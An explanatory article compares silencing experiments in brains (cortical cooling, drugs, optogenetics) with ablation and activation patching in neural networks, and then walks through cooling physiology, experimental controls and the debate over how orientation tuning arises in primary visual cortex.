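# Cortical cooling and network ablation as tests of how brains and AI models compute

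## What a silencing experiment can show

A silencing experiment stops one part of a brain or artificial neural network from contributing and measures what changes in the rest. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke traced speech disorders to lesions, or permanent damage, in particular regions of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. They had to rely on injuries their patients already had. Experimenters can now silence healthy tissue temporarily with cold, drugs or light, which is called inactivation. AI researchers use ablation, in which they overwrite the output of part of a trained network and run the network again. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on explaining neural networks, presents ablation as the counterpart of lesion studies in neuroscience.

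Silencing appeals to researchers in both fields because the experimenter causes the change, so whatever reliably follows is an effect of it. But the experiment measures how the rest of the system behaves without the silenced part. Researchers usually want to know what the part did before it was silenced, and inferring that from the measurement requires further assumptions.

### The visual system and its connections

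The retina detects light and sends signals to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, which passes them to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. V1 sends signals to V2, which sends them on to areas such as V4 and MT, which is specialised for motion. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Most V1 neurons respond best to a bar or edge at a particular angle, which is called orientation tuning.

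Drawn as a line, the route runs from retina to thalamus to V1 to higher areas. The real wiring also runs sideways and backwards.

| Connection | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | from an earlier stage to a later one | thalamus to V1, V1 to V2 |
| Lateral | between neurons at the same stage | one V1 neuron to another |
| Feedback | from a later stage to an earlier one | V2 or MT to V1, V1 to thalamus |

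Lateral and feedback connections let activity return to where it started, an arrangement called recurrence.

Suppose an electrode in V1 records a neuron that fires at a vertical bar but not a horizontal one. The neuron's input from the thalamus may already strongly favour vertical bars. Or it may favour them only slightly, and neighbouring V1 neurons or feedback from V2 may sharpen the preference. All these sources are active together while the bar is on the screen, and the electrode records only the neuron's response to their sum. Timing helps separate them a little, since feedback cannot arrive before V2 has fired, but the responses of successive areas soon overlap.

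To find out what information a system uses, researchers have to interfere with it, because recording from more neurons shows only what information is present. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses the word. Similarly, a researcher may be able to decode a stimulus from the activity of some neurons or units even if no later stage does so. On the philosophical account of causation that Millière and Buckner adopt, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. Experiments on the cortex seldom hold every other variable fixed. Silencing V2, for example, alters V1, V4 and MT at once, and each of those alters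 the others.

### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial network is made of layers of units, each of which combines many numbers into one and passes it on. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, "unit" often means a channel, which is one learned filter applied at every position in the image.

Language models use a different design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP block, a bank of units that works on each position separately. Every head and block reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that because these results add up, a head in an early layer can influence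 any later layer directly. The five models they compared have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between roughly 229,000 and 350,000 individual MLP units, so the number of parts depends heavily on what counts as one. Within a single pass, nothing flows back to an earlier layer, so ablating a head changes only what comes after it, which makes the consequences much easier to trace than in cortex.

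Researchers can also silence a direction in a layer's activity, even though a direction has no physical location. The activity of a layer with a thousand units is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a weighted mixture of the units. If h is the activity and d is a direction of length one, then h − (h·d)d is the same activity without its component along d. Subtracting that component removes whatever the mixture carried without silencing any single unit.

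### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the same part's output on a different input, drawn at random.

The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation can change the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a reference average, μ, and a variation that depends on the input, δ(x). Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda with the example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the text is. Later layers have adapted to this constant during training, so zeroing the head may wreck the model even though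 the head conveys nothing about the input. Mean ablation leaves the 100 in place. When the 2024 study mean-ablated the first-layer heads of a small transformer trained on number sequences, the error doubled but remained tiny, rising from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The study concluded that these heads' outputs hardly depended on their inputs.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general case for mean and resample ablation over zero ablation. Zero is an arbitrary value that can push a model into states it never enters in normal use, which makes its output hard to interpret. Mean and resample ablation keep the model nearer its usual range. They delete only the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs, so if every input is an English question, whatever the part contributes to recognising English questions survives. This allows a researcher to isolate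 a narrow task, but it also makes the result depend on the set. Researchers must also decide how to compute the mean. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes it over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text, and leaves the marker at the start of the text unchanged, because heads may read from that position when no token gives them a strong signal.

Zero ablation is still useful. *Thinking Sparks!* kept it because the feasible forms of mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. The paper took a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely. The same caution applies to cooling, because a brain area that stops firing loses its steady background activity as well as its response to the stimulus. Complete inactivation is therefore closer to zero ablation than to the other two.

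### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose silencing a part has changed something. The experimenter may then want to claim any of the following.

1. The part affects the outcome.
2. The part is necessary for the outcome under the tested conditions.
3. The part acts on the outcome through a particular path.
4. The part carries out a particular computation.

At a minimum, silencing part of a system can show that the part has an effect. Even this requires a comparison, because removing almost anything from a working system may do some harm. Li and Subramani therefore also ablate a random set of components, equal in number and kind to the set under test, and count only the damage beyond what the random ablation causes.

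Silencing part of the brain can test whether that part is necessary for a function. The best-known case from medicine is the patient H.M., who lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* says the main strength of such evidence is that it shows the direction of causation, but calls the method only quasi-experimental because a patient may have had other impairments before the damage. Reversible inactivation handles this problem better because researchers can measure the same animal, and often the same neuron, with and without the part working.

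The second claim is limited to the tested conditions because a part may be dispensable for one task and essential for another. A part may also be essential for everything, so it can be necessary for addition without doing anything specific to addition. Li and Subramani looked for the circuit behind each of six tasks, a circuit being a small set of components that is supposed to produce one behaviour. When they built circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of the other tasks. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points.

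Testing whether one area affects another through a particular path requires intervening on that path. If cooling V2 weakens responses in V1, V1 may have lost direct feedback from V2, or the effect may pass through a third area that V2 also drives. Such indirect effects can be surprising. In the Sprague effect, which researchers described first in cats and later in humans, a second lesion reverses the deficit that a first one caused. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* reports a theory that the deficit comes from a disturbed balance of inhibition between two competing regions, so damaging both can impair the system less than damaging one. The first lesion alone would have suggested that the damaged region directly performed the lost function. In an artificial network, an experimenter can change what one attention head sends to one later component and leave its other connections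 untouched, which is far harder to do between two areas of cortex.

Ordinary silencing is poorly suited to testing the last claim, the one about computation. *Causal Abstraction* formally describes an ablation study with a model of only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the part is intact. None of these represents what the part computes. To test that, an experimenter has to change the part's content and predict the specific error that results. Activation patching, a relative of resample ablation, makes this possible. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model completes "The capital of Germany is", and the experimenter replaces one component's activity with its activity from a run on the same sentence about France. If the model now answers "Paris", the component evidently carries information about which country is in question, because damage alone would be unlikely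 to produce that answer.

The psychologist Richard Gregory gave the standard warning against inferring what a part computes from the fact that a system needs it, in a 1961 chapter, "The brain as an engineering problem". Removing a resistor from a radio may make the radio howl, but this doesn't show that the resistor's job was to suppress howling. The resistor might, for example, have set the working conditions of an amplifier, and without it some of the amplifier's output returns to the input and builds up into a howl. In a filmed interview in 2006, *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, Gregory repeated the example and said that many neurologists make the same mistake when they see a symptom after damage and conclude that the lost tissue had been preventing it. He said that a removal leaves "a modified total system", in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings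 have changed. He accepted a very broad localisation of functions in the brain, but objected to inferring the job of each piece from the effects of damage, and he thought that recording and brain imaging face much the same problem.

The radio easily passes the first two tests, since the resistor affects the sound and clear reception needs it. But these facts don't establish the resistor's function, even though the effect is large, repeatable and confined to one component. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* makes the same point about computer chips, where a transistor that one video game cannot start without is not specialized for that game.

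### Distributed codes and redundancy

Unlike Gregory's radio, brains and trained networks often lack parts with separate jobs. In a distributed code, many units carry each item and each unit helps carry many items. Leibovic gives the example of a visual cell that responds vigorously to an edge at 30 degrees and progressively less as the edge turns away from that angle, but whose response also varies with movement and colour. The edge can therefore be identified from the pattern across many such cells, but not from one cell's firing alone. Millière and Buckner describe the same property in artificial networks, which can represent more features than they have units, though with some interference. As an invented example of how this affects silencing, let two units represent three features, A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). Zeroing the first unit wipes out A and leaves B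 and C easy to tell apart, so the unit looks like a detector for A, although it also took part in the code for B and C. Zeroing the second leaves A untouched and makes B and C identical. Both effects are real, but neither unit has the single function that its removal suggests. Inferring the site of damage from a symptom is no safer. Some researchers once assumed that anyone with Broca's aphasia, a difficulty in producing speech, must have damage to Broca's area. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* objects that, where a distributed system is responsible, the symptom shows only that some part of the system is damaged.

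Redundancy, where more than one part can do the same job, largely undermines the opposite inference, that a part has no function because silencing it has no effect. An early ablation study removed the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT one at a time, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises the result as most heads contributing very little. Most heads may in fact do very little, but it is equally possible that other heads can do the job of each one removed, or that later components change their output to offset the loss, as happens in some language models. Only removing several parts together can distinguish these possibilities. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, a simulation study of brain damage, treats the need for a particular combination of lesions to cause a deficit as the sign that different structures can do the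 same job. Redundancy also makes necessity a poor measure of contribution, since two parts may both be fully doing the same job while neither is necessary.

### When a test can decide between models

Despite these problems, a silencing test of a brain or network is informative to the extent that rival models predict different results. Suppose an engineer has two candidate circuit diagrams for Gregory's radio, and only one predicts a howl when the resistor is removed. The howl is then evidence for that diagram, whereas without a diagram the engineer couldn't tell what it implies about the circuit. The result of a test multiplies the odds of model A over model B by P(result | A) / P(result | B). If both models predict a weaker response with a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 1, so seeing the weaker response leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it looks.

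Two models explain orientation tuning in V1 differently. In the feedforward model, a V1 neuron's thalamic inputs come from points along a line in the visual field, so their sum already prefers one angle. In the lateral model, the thalamic input is only weakly tuned, and other cortical neurons sharpen it. If an experimenter silences the cortical neurons but leaves the thalamic input running, the neuron's response may shrink under either model. The remaining response should be as sharply tuned as before under the feedforward model, but much more broadly tuned under the lateral model. The experimenter therefore has to measure the width of the tuning as well as the size of the response.

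## How cooling silences cortex, and the controls it needs

Comparing the two models of orientation tuning requires silencing V1 but not the thalamus, and testing feedback requires silencing V2 but not V1. Cooling nearly achieves this selective silencing within minutes, and the tissue recovers when it warms up. But the cold also spreads into neighbouring tissue, and mild cooling makes neurons easier to excite.

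### What falling temperature does to a neuron

At rest, the inside of a cortical neuron is about −70 millivolts (mV) relative to the outside, mainly because potassium ions leak out through channels in the membrane. Signals from other neurons raise this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, sodium channels open, positive ions rush in, and the neuron fires a spike. Potassium channels then bring the voltage back down, which allows the sodium channels to reset.

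Cold weakens the potassium channels but largely spares the sodium channels, as Volgushev, Vidyasagar and colleagues found in *Membrane properties and spike generation in rat visual cortical cells* (2000) by cooling slices of rat cortex from 35 to 7 °C. The same group studied the effects on signalling between neurons in *Synaptic Transmission in the Neocortex During Reversible Cooling* (2000). The resting voltage rose by an average of 1.3 mV for each degree of cooling, which brought it closer to the threshold in most cells. Spikes grew broader because the potassium channels took longer to end them. Signals also arrived later. In one cell, the delay between an electric shock to the slice and the cell's response grew from 3.4 milliseconds at 29 °C to 8.5 milliseconds at 20 °C.

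Cooling has opposing effects on transmitter release, the chemical step by which one neuron signals to the next. It broadens spikes, which lets more calcium into the end of the axon and favours release, but it also slows the chemistry, which hinders release. In the slices, these effects roughly cancelled down to about 20 °C, and the size of the response changed little. Below that, the responses shrank in every cell.

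Neurons therefore pass through a stage of heightened excitability on the way to silence. Volgushev and colleagues gave ten cells shocks slightly too weak to make them fire at about 30 °C, then cooled the slice without changing the shocks. Seven began to fire, typically between 18 and 24 °C, and stopped again with further cooling. Cells in this state can make others fire. In *The Influence of Cold Temperature on Cellular Excitability of Hippocampal Networks* (2012), all 25 neurons in one test fired as the temperature dropped, but only five did so after the researchers had blocked the synapses. In living animals the total number of spikes usually falls anyway, because a cooled neuron may fire its first spike more readily, but cold suppresses the repeated firing that would follow.

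With further cooling, the voltage stays so high that the sodium channels cannot reset, and the neuron can no longer fire. Physiologists call this a depolarisation block.

### The disputed temperature of silence

Many researchers who cool cortex treat 20 °C as the temperature at which it falls silent. *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance* (2019), for example, reports that evoked activity is lost below 20 °C and returns to normal above 24 °C. Volgushev and colleagues put complete silence well below 10 °C, because strong shocks still produced spikes in their slices at 9 °C. They also cite earlier recordings in living animals, made with a thermometer glued to the electrode, in which visual responses usually disappeared below 10 °C but a few cells still responded at 5 °C.

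Part of this gap may come from what each group counts as silence. A neuron at 20 °C can fire if its input is strong enough, but its neighbours are cold too, so the input it receives may be too weak or too spread out in time. That could explain a large drop in activity at 20 °C, but not the visual responses that survived at lower temperatures. Girardin and Martin (2009), in *Cooling in Cat Visual Cortex*, also recorded visual responses from V1 neurons while the surface above them was below 10 °C. It seems safer to assume that cooling to 20 °C greatly reduces activity and that stopping it takes 10 °C or lower.

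The difference matters most for negative results. If cooling V2 changes V1, then V2 affects V1, even if a few V2 neurons were still firing. But when V1 doesn't change, any V2 neurons still firing may have given it enough input.

### Plates, loops and chips

Early experimenters pressed a chilled plate against the brain or against the dura, the tough membrane around it. Some plates covered several cortical areas at once, and the deep layers were hard to cool. Girardin and Martin cite measurements in which a plate on the dura had to be at −8.5 °C to bring tissue 2 mm down to 10 °C. Cooling far below freezing is risky because two or three minutes at −6 °C can destroy the upper layers of cortex.

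The usual device is now the cryoloop, a small loop of steel tubing that carries chilled alcohol. Surgeons can bend it to fit the brain's surface or the inside of a fold and leave it in place for repeated sessions. In a 2026 study of monkeys, *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex*, the loops took 5–10 minutes to reach a stable 5 °C. The researchers kept the cortex cold for 30–60 minutes at a time, and the brain returned to normal temperature about two minutes after cooling stopped.

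*Fabrication of an inexpensive, implantable cooling device for reversible brain deactivation* (Cooke, Goldring and colleagues, 2012) describes a softer alternative to the cryoloop, called a cooling chip. The chip is thin silicone tubing embedded in a flexible polymer, and its materials cost a few dollars. Its thermometer sits in the cortex and controls the pump, whereas a standard cryoloop's thermometer measures the temperature of the loop. The chip can cool cortex from 37 to 20 °C in under three minutes and hold it within 0.3 °C of the target. A loop inside a fold cools both walls equally, but the polymer can insulate one side of a chip so that it cools only one wall.

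Even an accurate reading of a loop's temperature can be misleading, because the cortex may be warmer than the loop. In Girardin and Martin's experiments, the brain's surface was about four degrees warmer than the loop touching it. In the anterior cingulate experiment, one monkey stopped working at the planned 1–3 °C, so the researchers ran its loops at 14–15 °C. They suspected that these loops touched the cortex directly, while the other monkey's sat a fraction of a millimetre away. The same loop temperature could have silenced quite different amounts of tissue in the two animals.

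### How far the cold spreads

A cooled region has no sharp edge. Girardin and Martin cite a measurement of 20 °C in cortex 2 mm to the side of a probe at 3 °C. If the temperature rises evenly, that is (20 − 3) / 2 = 8.5 °C per millimetre, and the surroundings of the probe look like this:

- Tissue below 10 °C, which is reliably silent, extends only about 0.8 mm from the probe.
- Tissue between 18 and 24 °C, where neurons are often unusually excitable, lies roughly 1.8 to 2.5 mm away.
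- Normal brain temperature, about 36 °C, returns only at nearly 4 mm.

V1 and V2 share a border, so an electrode in V1 can easily be within 4 mm of a cooled part of V2. If the neuron it records responds less during cooling, the cause may be the loss of feedback from V2 or the cooling of the neuron itself.

The even rise is a simplification, and measured gradients vary widely. Girardin and Martin found 6 to 8.5 °C per millimetre of depth in cat cortex, while earlier reports gave 2 to 10. *Silencing "Top-Down" Cortical Signals Affects Spike-Responses of Neurons* (2017) gives 5 to 6 for cats, and the anterior cingulate study uses 10 to 20 for monkeys. The gradient depends on the device, its contact with the brain and nearby blood vessels. In marmosets, Jeschke, Ohl and Wang (2022), in *Effects of Cortical Cooling on Sound Processing in Auditory Cortex and Thalamus*, measured 20 °C about 1.5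 mm from a probe at 5–6 °C. In ferrets, *Acute Inactivation of Primary Auditory Cortex Causes a Sound Localisation Deficit* (2017) reports that cortex more than half a millimetre outside the loop stayed at or above 20 °C.

Estimates of the silenced area depend on both an assumed temperature gradient and an assumed temperature at which cortex falls silent, so the uncertainties compound. *Callosal Influence on Visual Receptive Fields* (2018) uses a silencing threshold of 20 °C and a gradient of 10 to 15 °C per millimetre. With those figures, a 5 × 3 mm loop at 2 °C silences about 8 × 6 mm of cortex. If the threshold is 10 °C instead, the same loop silences roughly 6 × 4 mm, about half as much.

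Cooling can also spread to deeper tissue or through the blood. Coomber, Edwards and colleagues (2011), in *Cortical Inactivation by Cooling in Small Animals*, cooled the auditory cortex of guinea pigs with a loop at 2 °C and found that the thalamus and midbrain cooled by only about 4 °C. They judged this too little to reduce neural activity directly. But if thalamic cells behave like the cortical cells in the slice experiments, cooling them by 4 °C would raise their resting voltage by about 5 mV and make them easier to excite.

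### The feedback experiment and its controls

To test feedback, experimenters record how a neuron in one area responds to a fixed set of stimuli before a later area is cooled, while it is cold, and after it has warmed up. Nassi, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues (2014) used this method in two awake monkeys in *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization*. They implanted three cryoloops in the fold that contains parts of V2 and V3, and recorded from V1 neurons whose receptive fields lay in the matching part of the visual field. The monkeys held their gaze still while striped patterns of different sizes and contrasts drifted across the receptive field. The recordings before and during cooling took 40–60 minutes in total.

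Cooling V2 and V3 can also change V1 indirectly, through V4 and MT or through the thalamus. Jeschke and colleagues cooled the auditory cortex of awake marmosets and recorded in the auditory thalamus, where spontaneous firing increased and responses to sound went up in some neurons and down in others. Cortical axons excite thalamic neurons directly but can also inhibit them through an intermediate group of cells, which would allow changes in both directions. These changes then alter the signals the thalamus sends back to the cortex. The ring of excitable tissue around a cooled patch may also send out extra spikes, so cooling may add signals as well as remove them.

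No single control deals with all of this. The most direct check on leaking cold is a thermometer at the recording site, but researchers have usually measured temperature and neural activity in separate experiments. Girardin and Martin propose using the width of the spikes to detect cooling. When they cooled V1 and recorded there, spikes became broader in 53 of 57 comparisons, by 50% on average across all 57. The change is audible through a loudspeaker, where each spike's click sounds duller. If a neuron's response changes while its spikes keep their normal width, the neuron is probably warm and its input has changed.

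The cortex's map of the visual field provides another check, because cooling part of V2 silences only the feedback that concerns one part of the visual field. Nassi and colleagues found no effect at V1 sites whose receptive fields lay outside that part. They also found no tendency for neurons nearer the V1/V2 border to change more, although leaking cold should have affected them most. These results are good evidence against leaking cold and any general change in the animal's alertness, but they don't rule out an indirect route through V4 or the thalamus, which also contain maps of the visual field.

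Checking whether cooling acts through an indirect route requires measuring the signals on that route. In *Intercollicular commissural connections refine the representation of sound frequency and level* (2014), researchers cooled one side of the auditory midbrain and recorded on the other. They had verified that the recorded side's input from earlier stages did not change, so that input could not explain the effects. The equivalent check in vision would be to record the thalamic input to V1 while V2 is cold.

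If a neuron's activity recovers after rewarming, slow drift, such as a shifting electrode or a tiring animal, is less likely to explain the change seen during cooling. Recovery is hard to show because the electrode has to keep recording the same neuron throughout. Nassi and colleagues showed it for 19 of the 64 units they had recorded before and during cooling. Recovery is also not always complete. Of the 29 cells that Girardin and Martin followed after rewarming, 15 had returned to their earlier level of spontaneous firing, nine fired more than before and five fired less. Some cells may fire more because synapses release more transmitter as they warm.

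Two changes to the schedule help with drift and with the unsteady periods between conditions. Some sessions in the parietal study ran in the order control, cooling, control, cooling, and a steady drift could not produce results that alternated in the same way. *Meta-adaptation in the auditory midbrain under cortical influence* (2016) describes a protocol for 29 neurons in which the researchers presented sounds only after the temperature had settled, to avoid recording while the cortex passed through its excitable stage.

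Behaviour can show whether the cooling worked. The parietal researchers confirmed that the loops had disrupted the area by testing their monkeys on a choice between two targets and on free viewing of pictures. They ran these tests in separate sessions from the main recordings, which helps because an animal that starts failing at a task may try a new strategy, and that can itself change how signals flow through the brain.

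### Cooling compared with drugs and light

Experimenters can silence neurons by injecting GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, or muscimol, a drug that activates GABA receptors. In optogenetic silencing, they use a virus to give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that light can control their firing.

| Method | Duration | Spread | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | minutes to start and stop; steady for an hour or so | a few millimetres, with a gradual edge | every cell in the cold tissue, and sometimes passing axons |
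| Muscimol | hours | grows as the drug diffuses | cells with GABA receptors; mostly spares passing axons |
| GABA | minutes, unless the supply continues | small, because tissue removes it quickly | as for muscimol |
| Optogenetics | a fraction of a second | tissue that has both the gene and enough light | a chosen cell type or connection |

Drugs suit small or deep targets. The spread of an injection can be estimated roughly from its volume by assuming it fills a sphere, V = (4/3)πr³. *Auditory Cortex Basal Activity Modulates Cochlear Responses in Chinchillas* (2012) uses this formula to predict that 3 microlitres of the anaesthetic lidocaine will spread about 0.9 mm in every direction. Cooke and colleagues point out that the silenced volume changes as the drug diffuses and breaks down, which makes it hard to reproduce from one session to the next.

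Silencing cortex with light is far faster than cooling it. De, El-Shamayleh and Horwitz (2020), in *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation*, made inhibitory neurons in V1 sensitive to light and used them to suppress their neighbours. Half of the suppressed sites returned to near-normal firing within 97.5 milliseconds after the light went off. The monkeys became much worse at detecting a faint pattern, but only when it fell in the receptive fields of the illuminated neurons. Because recovery is so fast, experimenters can alternate normal and silenced trials within seconds, which mostly removes the problem of drift.

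Light can also silence the connections from one area to another without shutting down the whole area they come from, which cooling cannot do. *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex* (2018) used a laser to do this to the feedback connections from V2 to V1. Cooling is still used in monkeys partly because it needs no foreign gene, and partly because, as Jeschke and colleagues note, light sources are bulky and have to be strong to reach the deep layers of the cortex.

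## Cooling primary visual cortex: do lateral connections create orientation tuning?

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered orientation tuning, proposed the feedforward model of it in 1962. Thalamic neurons have round receptive fields and respond about equally to every angle, so in this model the tuning comes entirely from how those fields line up in a row. They meant the model for simple cells, V1 neurons whose receptive fields have separate regions for light and dark.

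In 1995, two groups published versions of the lateral model that rely on recurrence within V1. Sompolinsky and Shapley (1997) explain in *New perspectives on the mechanisms for orientation selectivity* that in these models, V1 neurons that prefer similar angles excite one another, while inhibition reaches further, to neurons that prefer different angles. When a vertical bar appears, the neurons that prefer vertical therefore reinforce each other and suppress the others.

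Two facts made it plausible that lateral connections create orientation tuning. Cat simple cells are sharply tuned, and their firing drops to half its peak when the stimulus turns about 20° from the preferred angle. Also, most of the excitatory synapses in layer 4, the layer of cortex where most thalamic axons end, come from other cortical neurons. Sompolinsky (a co-author of one of the 1995 models) and Shapley thought the answer mattered a great deal. It would show whether one of the best-studied functions of the cortex is a filter applied to incoming signals, as Hubel and Wiesel's model implied, or whether the cortex's own activity shapes how it represents the world, as the recurrent models implied.

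### Amplifying and sharpening

Lateral connections could strengthen a response without changing its tuning. If a group of similar V1 neurons receives thalamic input h and the neurons return a fraction w of their response r to one another, the response settles where r = h + wr, so r = h/(1 − w). When w is 2/3, the response is three times the input at every stimulus orientation.

Lateral connections can sharpen the tuning only if they act differently on the average response and the part that varies with angle. Suppose the thalamic input is 1 + 0.2 cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred orientation. Suppose also that the lateral connections feed back the average with a weight of −1 (inhibition) and the varying part with a weight of 0.6. The same formula applies to each part separately. The average becomes 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the varying part becomes 0.2/(1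 − 0.6) = 0.5, so the response is 0.5 + 0.5 cos 2θ.

| | Preferred angle | 45° away | 90° away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamic input alone | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| With the amplifying network | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| With the sharpening network | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Silencing the cortex leaves both networks with the responses in the first row. The amplifying network loses two-thirds of its response at every angle, so its tuning curve keeps its shape. In the sharpening network, a neuron that did not respond to a bar at right angles to its preferred orientation now responds to that bar two-thirds as strongly as to one at the preferred orientation.

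In this example, silencing the sharpening network also raises the peak from 1.0 to 1.2, but that depends on the weights. With weights of −0.25 and 0.75, the same input becomes 0.8 + 0.8 cos 2θ, which peaks at 1.6. Silencing the network would then lower the peak to 1.2 and still broaden the tuning.

### Recording inside silenced neurons

A silenced neuron fires no spikes, so the test needs an electrode inside the cell to measure the voltage changes that its remaining inputs produce. Ferster, Chung and Wheat (1996), in *Orientation selectivity of thalamic input to simple cells of cat visual cortex*, made such recordings in simple cells while cooling the cortex to about 9 °C. The cold stopped most cortical neurons from firing, but signals from the thalamus still reached the recorded cell. The cats saw a grating of high-contrast light and dark stripes drift across the cell's receptive field at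 different angles.

Cooling made the responses much smaller but hardly changed the width of their tuning. Some of the loss occurred because cold weakens the thalamic synapses, so estimating the thalamus's normal share requires a correction. For example, if the cold halved every thalamic signal, a response that fell to 17% of its normal size would mean the thalamus normally supplied 34%. A later study of mice, *Tuned thalamic excitation is amplified by visual cortical circuits* (Lien and Scanziani, 2013), gives the thalamic share in the cat experiment as 37%. In the amplifier formula, the thalamic share is 1 − w, so w would be about 0.63.

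In 1998, Chung and Ferster repeated the test without cooling. They shocked the cortex electrically, which triggers inhibition strong enough to prevent spikes for hundreds of milliseconds, and measured the response to the grating during that time. About 46% of the response remained, and the tuning was again no broader. Chilled synapses cannot explain this result, and because it roughly agrees with the cooling experiment, the effect is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

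However, some cells in layer 6, the deepest layer, kept firing in the cooled cortex, and layer 6 sends axons to layer 4. If those cells were sharply tuned, they could have hidden some of the broadening that the recurrent models predict. Cooling also removes cortical inhibition as well as cortical excitation. The voltage in the warm cortex reflected thalamic excitation, cortical excitation and cortical inhibition, so matching curves did not establish that thalamic and cortical excitation had the same tuning.

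### Silencing mouse cortex with light

Two studies of mice in 2013 dealt with both problems. One was by Lien and Scanziani, and the other was *Linear Transformation of Thalamocortical input by Intracortical Excitation*, by Li, Ibrahim and colleagues. Both silenced V1 by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons. Lien and Scanziani saw no spikes during 2.6 seconds of light in any of the 14 neurons they checked. Li and colleagues found that the silencing extended through layer 6.

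Both groups used voltage clamp to separate excitation from inhibition. This technique holds a neuron at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there. At around −68 mV, inhibitory synapses pass almost no current, so nearly all the remaining current is excitatory. The researchers alternated normal and silenced trials in the same neuron to guard against drift.

Li and colleagues moved bars in 12 directions past the receptive fields of 19 layer 4 neurons. Silencing V1 reduced the excitation to 38% of normal on average, with a range of 19 to 71% across neurons. The strength of the tuning changed significantly in only two neurons. Lien and Scanziani found that the thalamus supplied 36% of the excitation during drifting gratings and 32% during small flashed squares. They regard these figures as upper limits, because silencing V1 also removes its feedback to the thalamus, and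 thalamic neurons may then fire more.

The loss of feedback could also have changed the tuning of the thalamic input, but this probably doesn't explain the 2013 results, because both groups recorded in the thalamus during silencing and found little or no change in orientation tuning. Silencing visual cortex can change other thalamic activity. *Brain State-Dependent Modulation of Thalamic Visual Processing by Cortico-Thalamic Feedback*, a study of awake mice, reports that it altered both the spontaneous firing of thalamic neurons and their responses to different rates of flicker.

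Lateral connections strengthen the signal to a neuron and also bring in input from a wider part of the visual field, even if they don't change its preferred angle. When Li and colleagues silenced V1, the area that could excite a neuron shrank from about 46° to 32° across, as measured with moving bars. Later researchers have built on the amplifier account. *Binocular matching of thalamocortical and intracortical circuits in the mouse visual cortex*, for instance, starts from the view that thalamic input determines the tuning of layer 4 neurons and that the cortex then amplifies it.

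### The part of the response that the cat experiments left out

A drifting grating makes each thalamic neuron's firing rise and fall as the stripes pass. Suppose two such neurons feed the same V1 cell. When the stripes lie along the row of their receptive fields, the neurons rise and fall together. If each fires at a rate of 1 + cos ωt, their sum is 2 + 2 cos ωt, which swings between 0 and 4. When the stripes lie across the row, one neuron may lag half a cycle behind the other. Its rate is then 1 − cos ωt, and the sum is a steady 2. The size of the swing depends strongly on the angle, but the average is 2 in both cases.

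Ferster and colleagues plotted only the size of the swing. Sompolinsky and Shapley objected that the full thalamic input must also include a large, untuned steady part beneath the measured curve. They added that even the measured curve was broad, since in most of the cooled cells the swing did not fall to half its peak until about 45° from the preferred angle, compared with 20° for a typical simple cell's spikes. They argued that the thalamic input therefore had only the weak bias that the recurrent models assume.

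Lien and Scanziani could check for the steady part because they measured both the swing and the total excitatory charge entering the neuron during the stimulus. They scored tuning with an index that is 0 when the response is equal at every angle and 1 when only one angle produces a response. For the thalamic input, the index was 0.23 for the swing and 0.026 for the total charge. At least in mice, then, the thalamic input has the untuned part that Sompolinsky and Shapley had predicted.

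The cortex also affected the two measures differently. The swing was tuned nearly the same in the cortical excitation (0.24) as in the thalamic excitation, as it would be in an amplifier. But the score for total charge rose from 0.026 with V1 silenced to 0.049 with V1 active, so lateral connections made the average excitation more selective. This change was much smaller than in the sharpening network above, whose index would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Still, the claim that the cortex amplifies without sharpening is accurate for the swing but only approximately true of total charge.

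Silencing V1 cannot by itself show why the thalamic input is tuned. The tuning could come from how the thalamic receptive fields are arranged, as Hubel and Wiesel thought, or from thalamic neurons that already prefer certain angles. If a V1 neuron received input from thalamic neurons that all fired most at the same angle, the total charge should peak at that angle too. The total charge was flat across angles, which is evidence against the second explanation.

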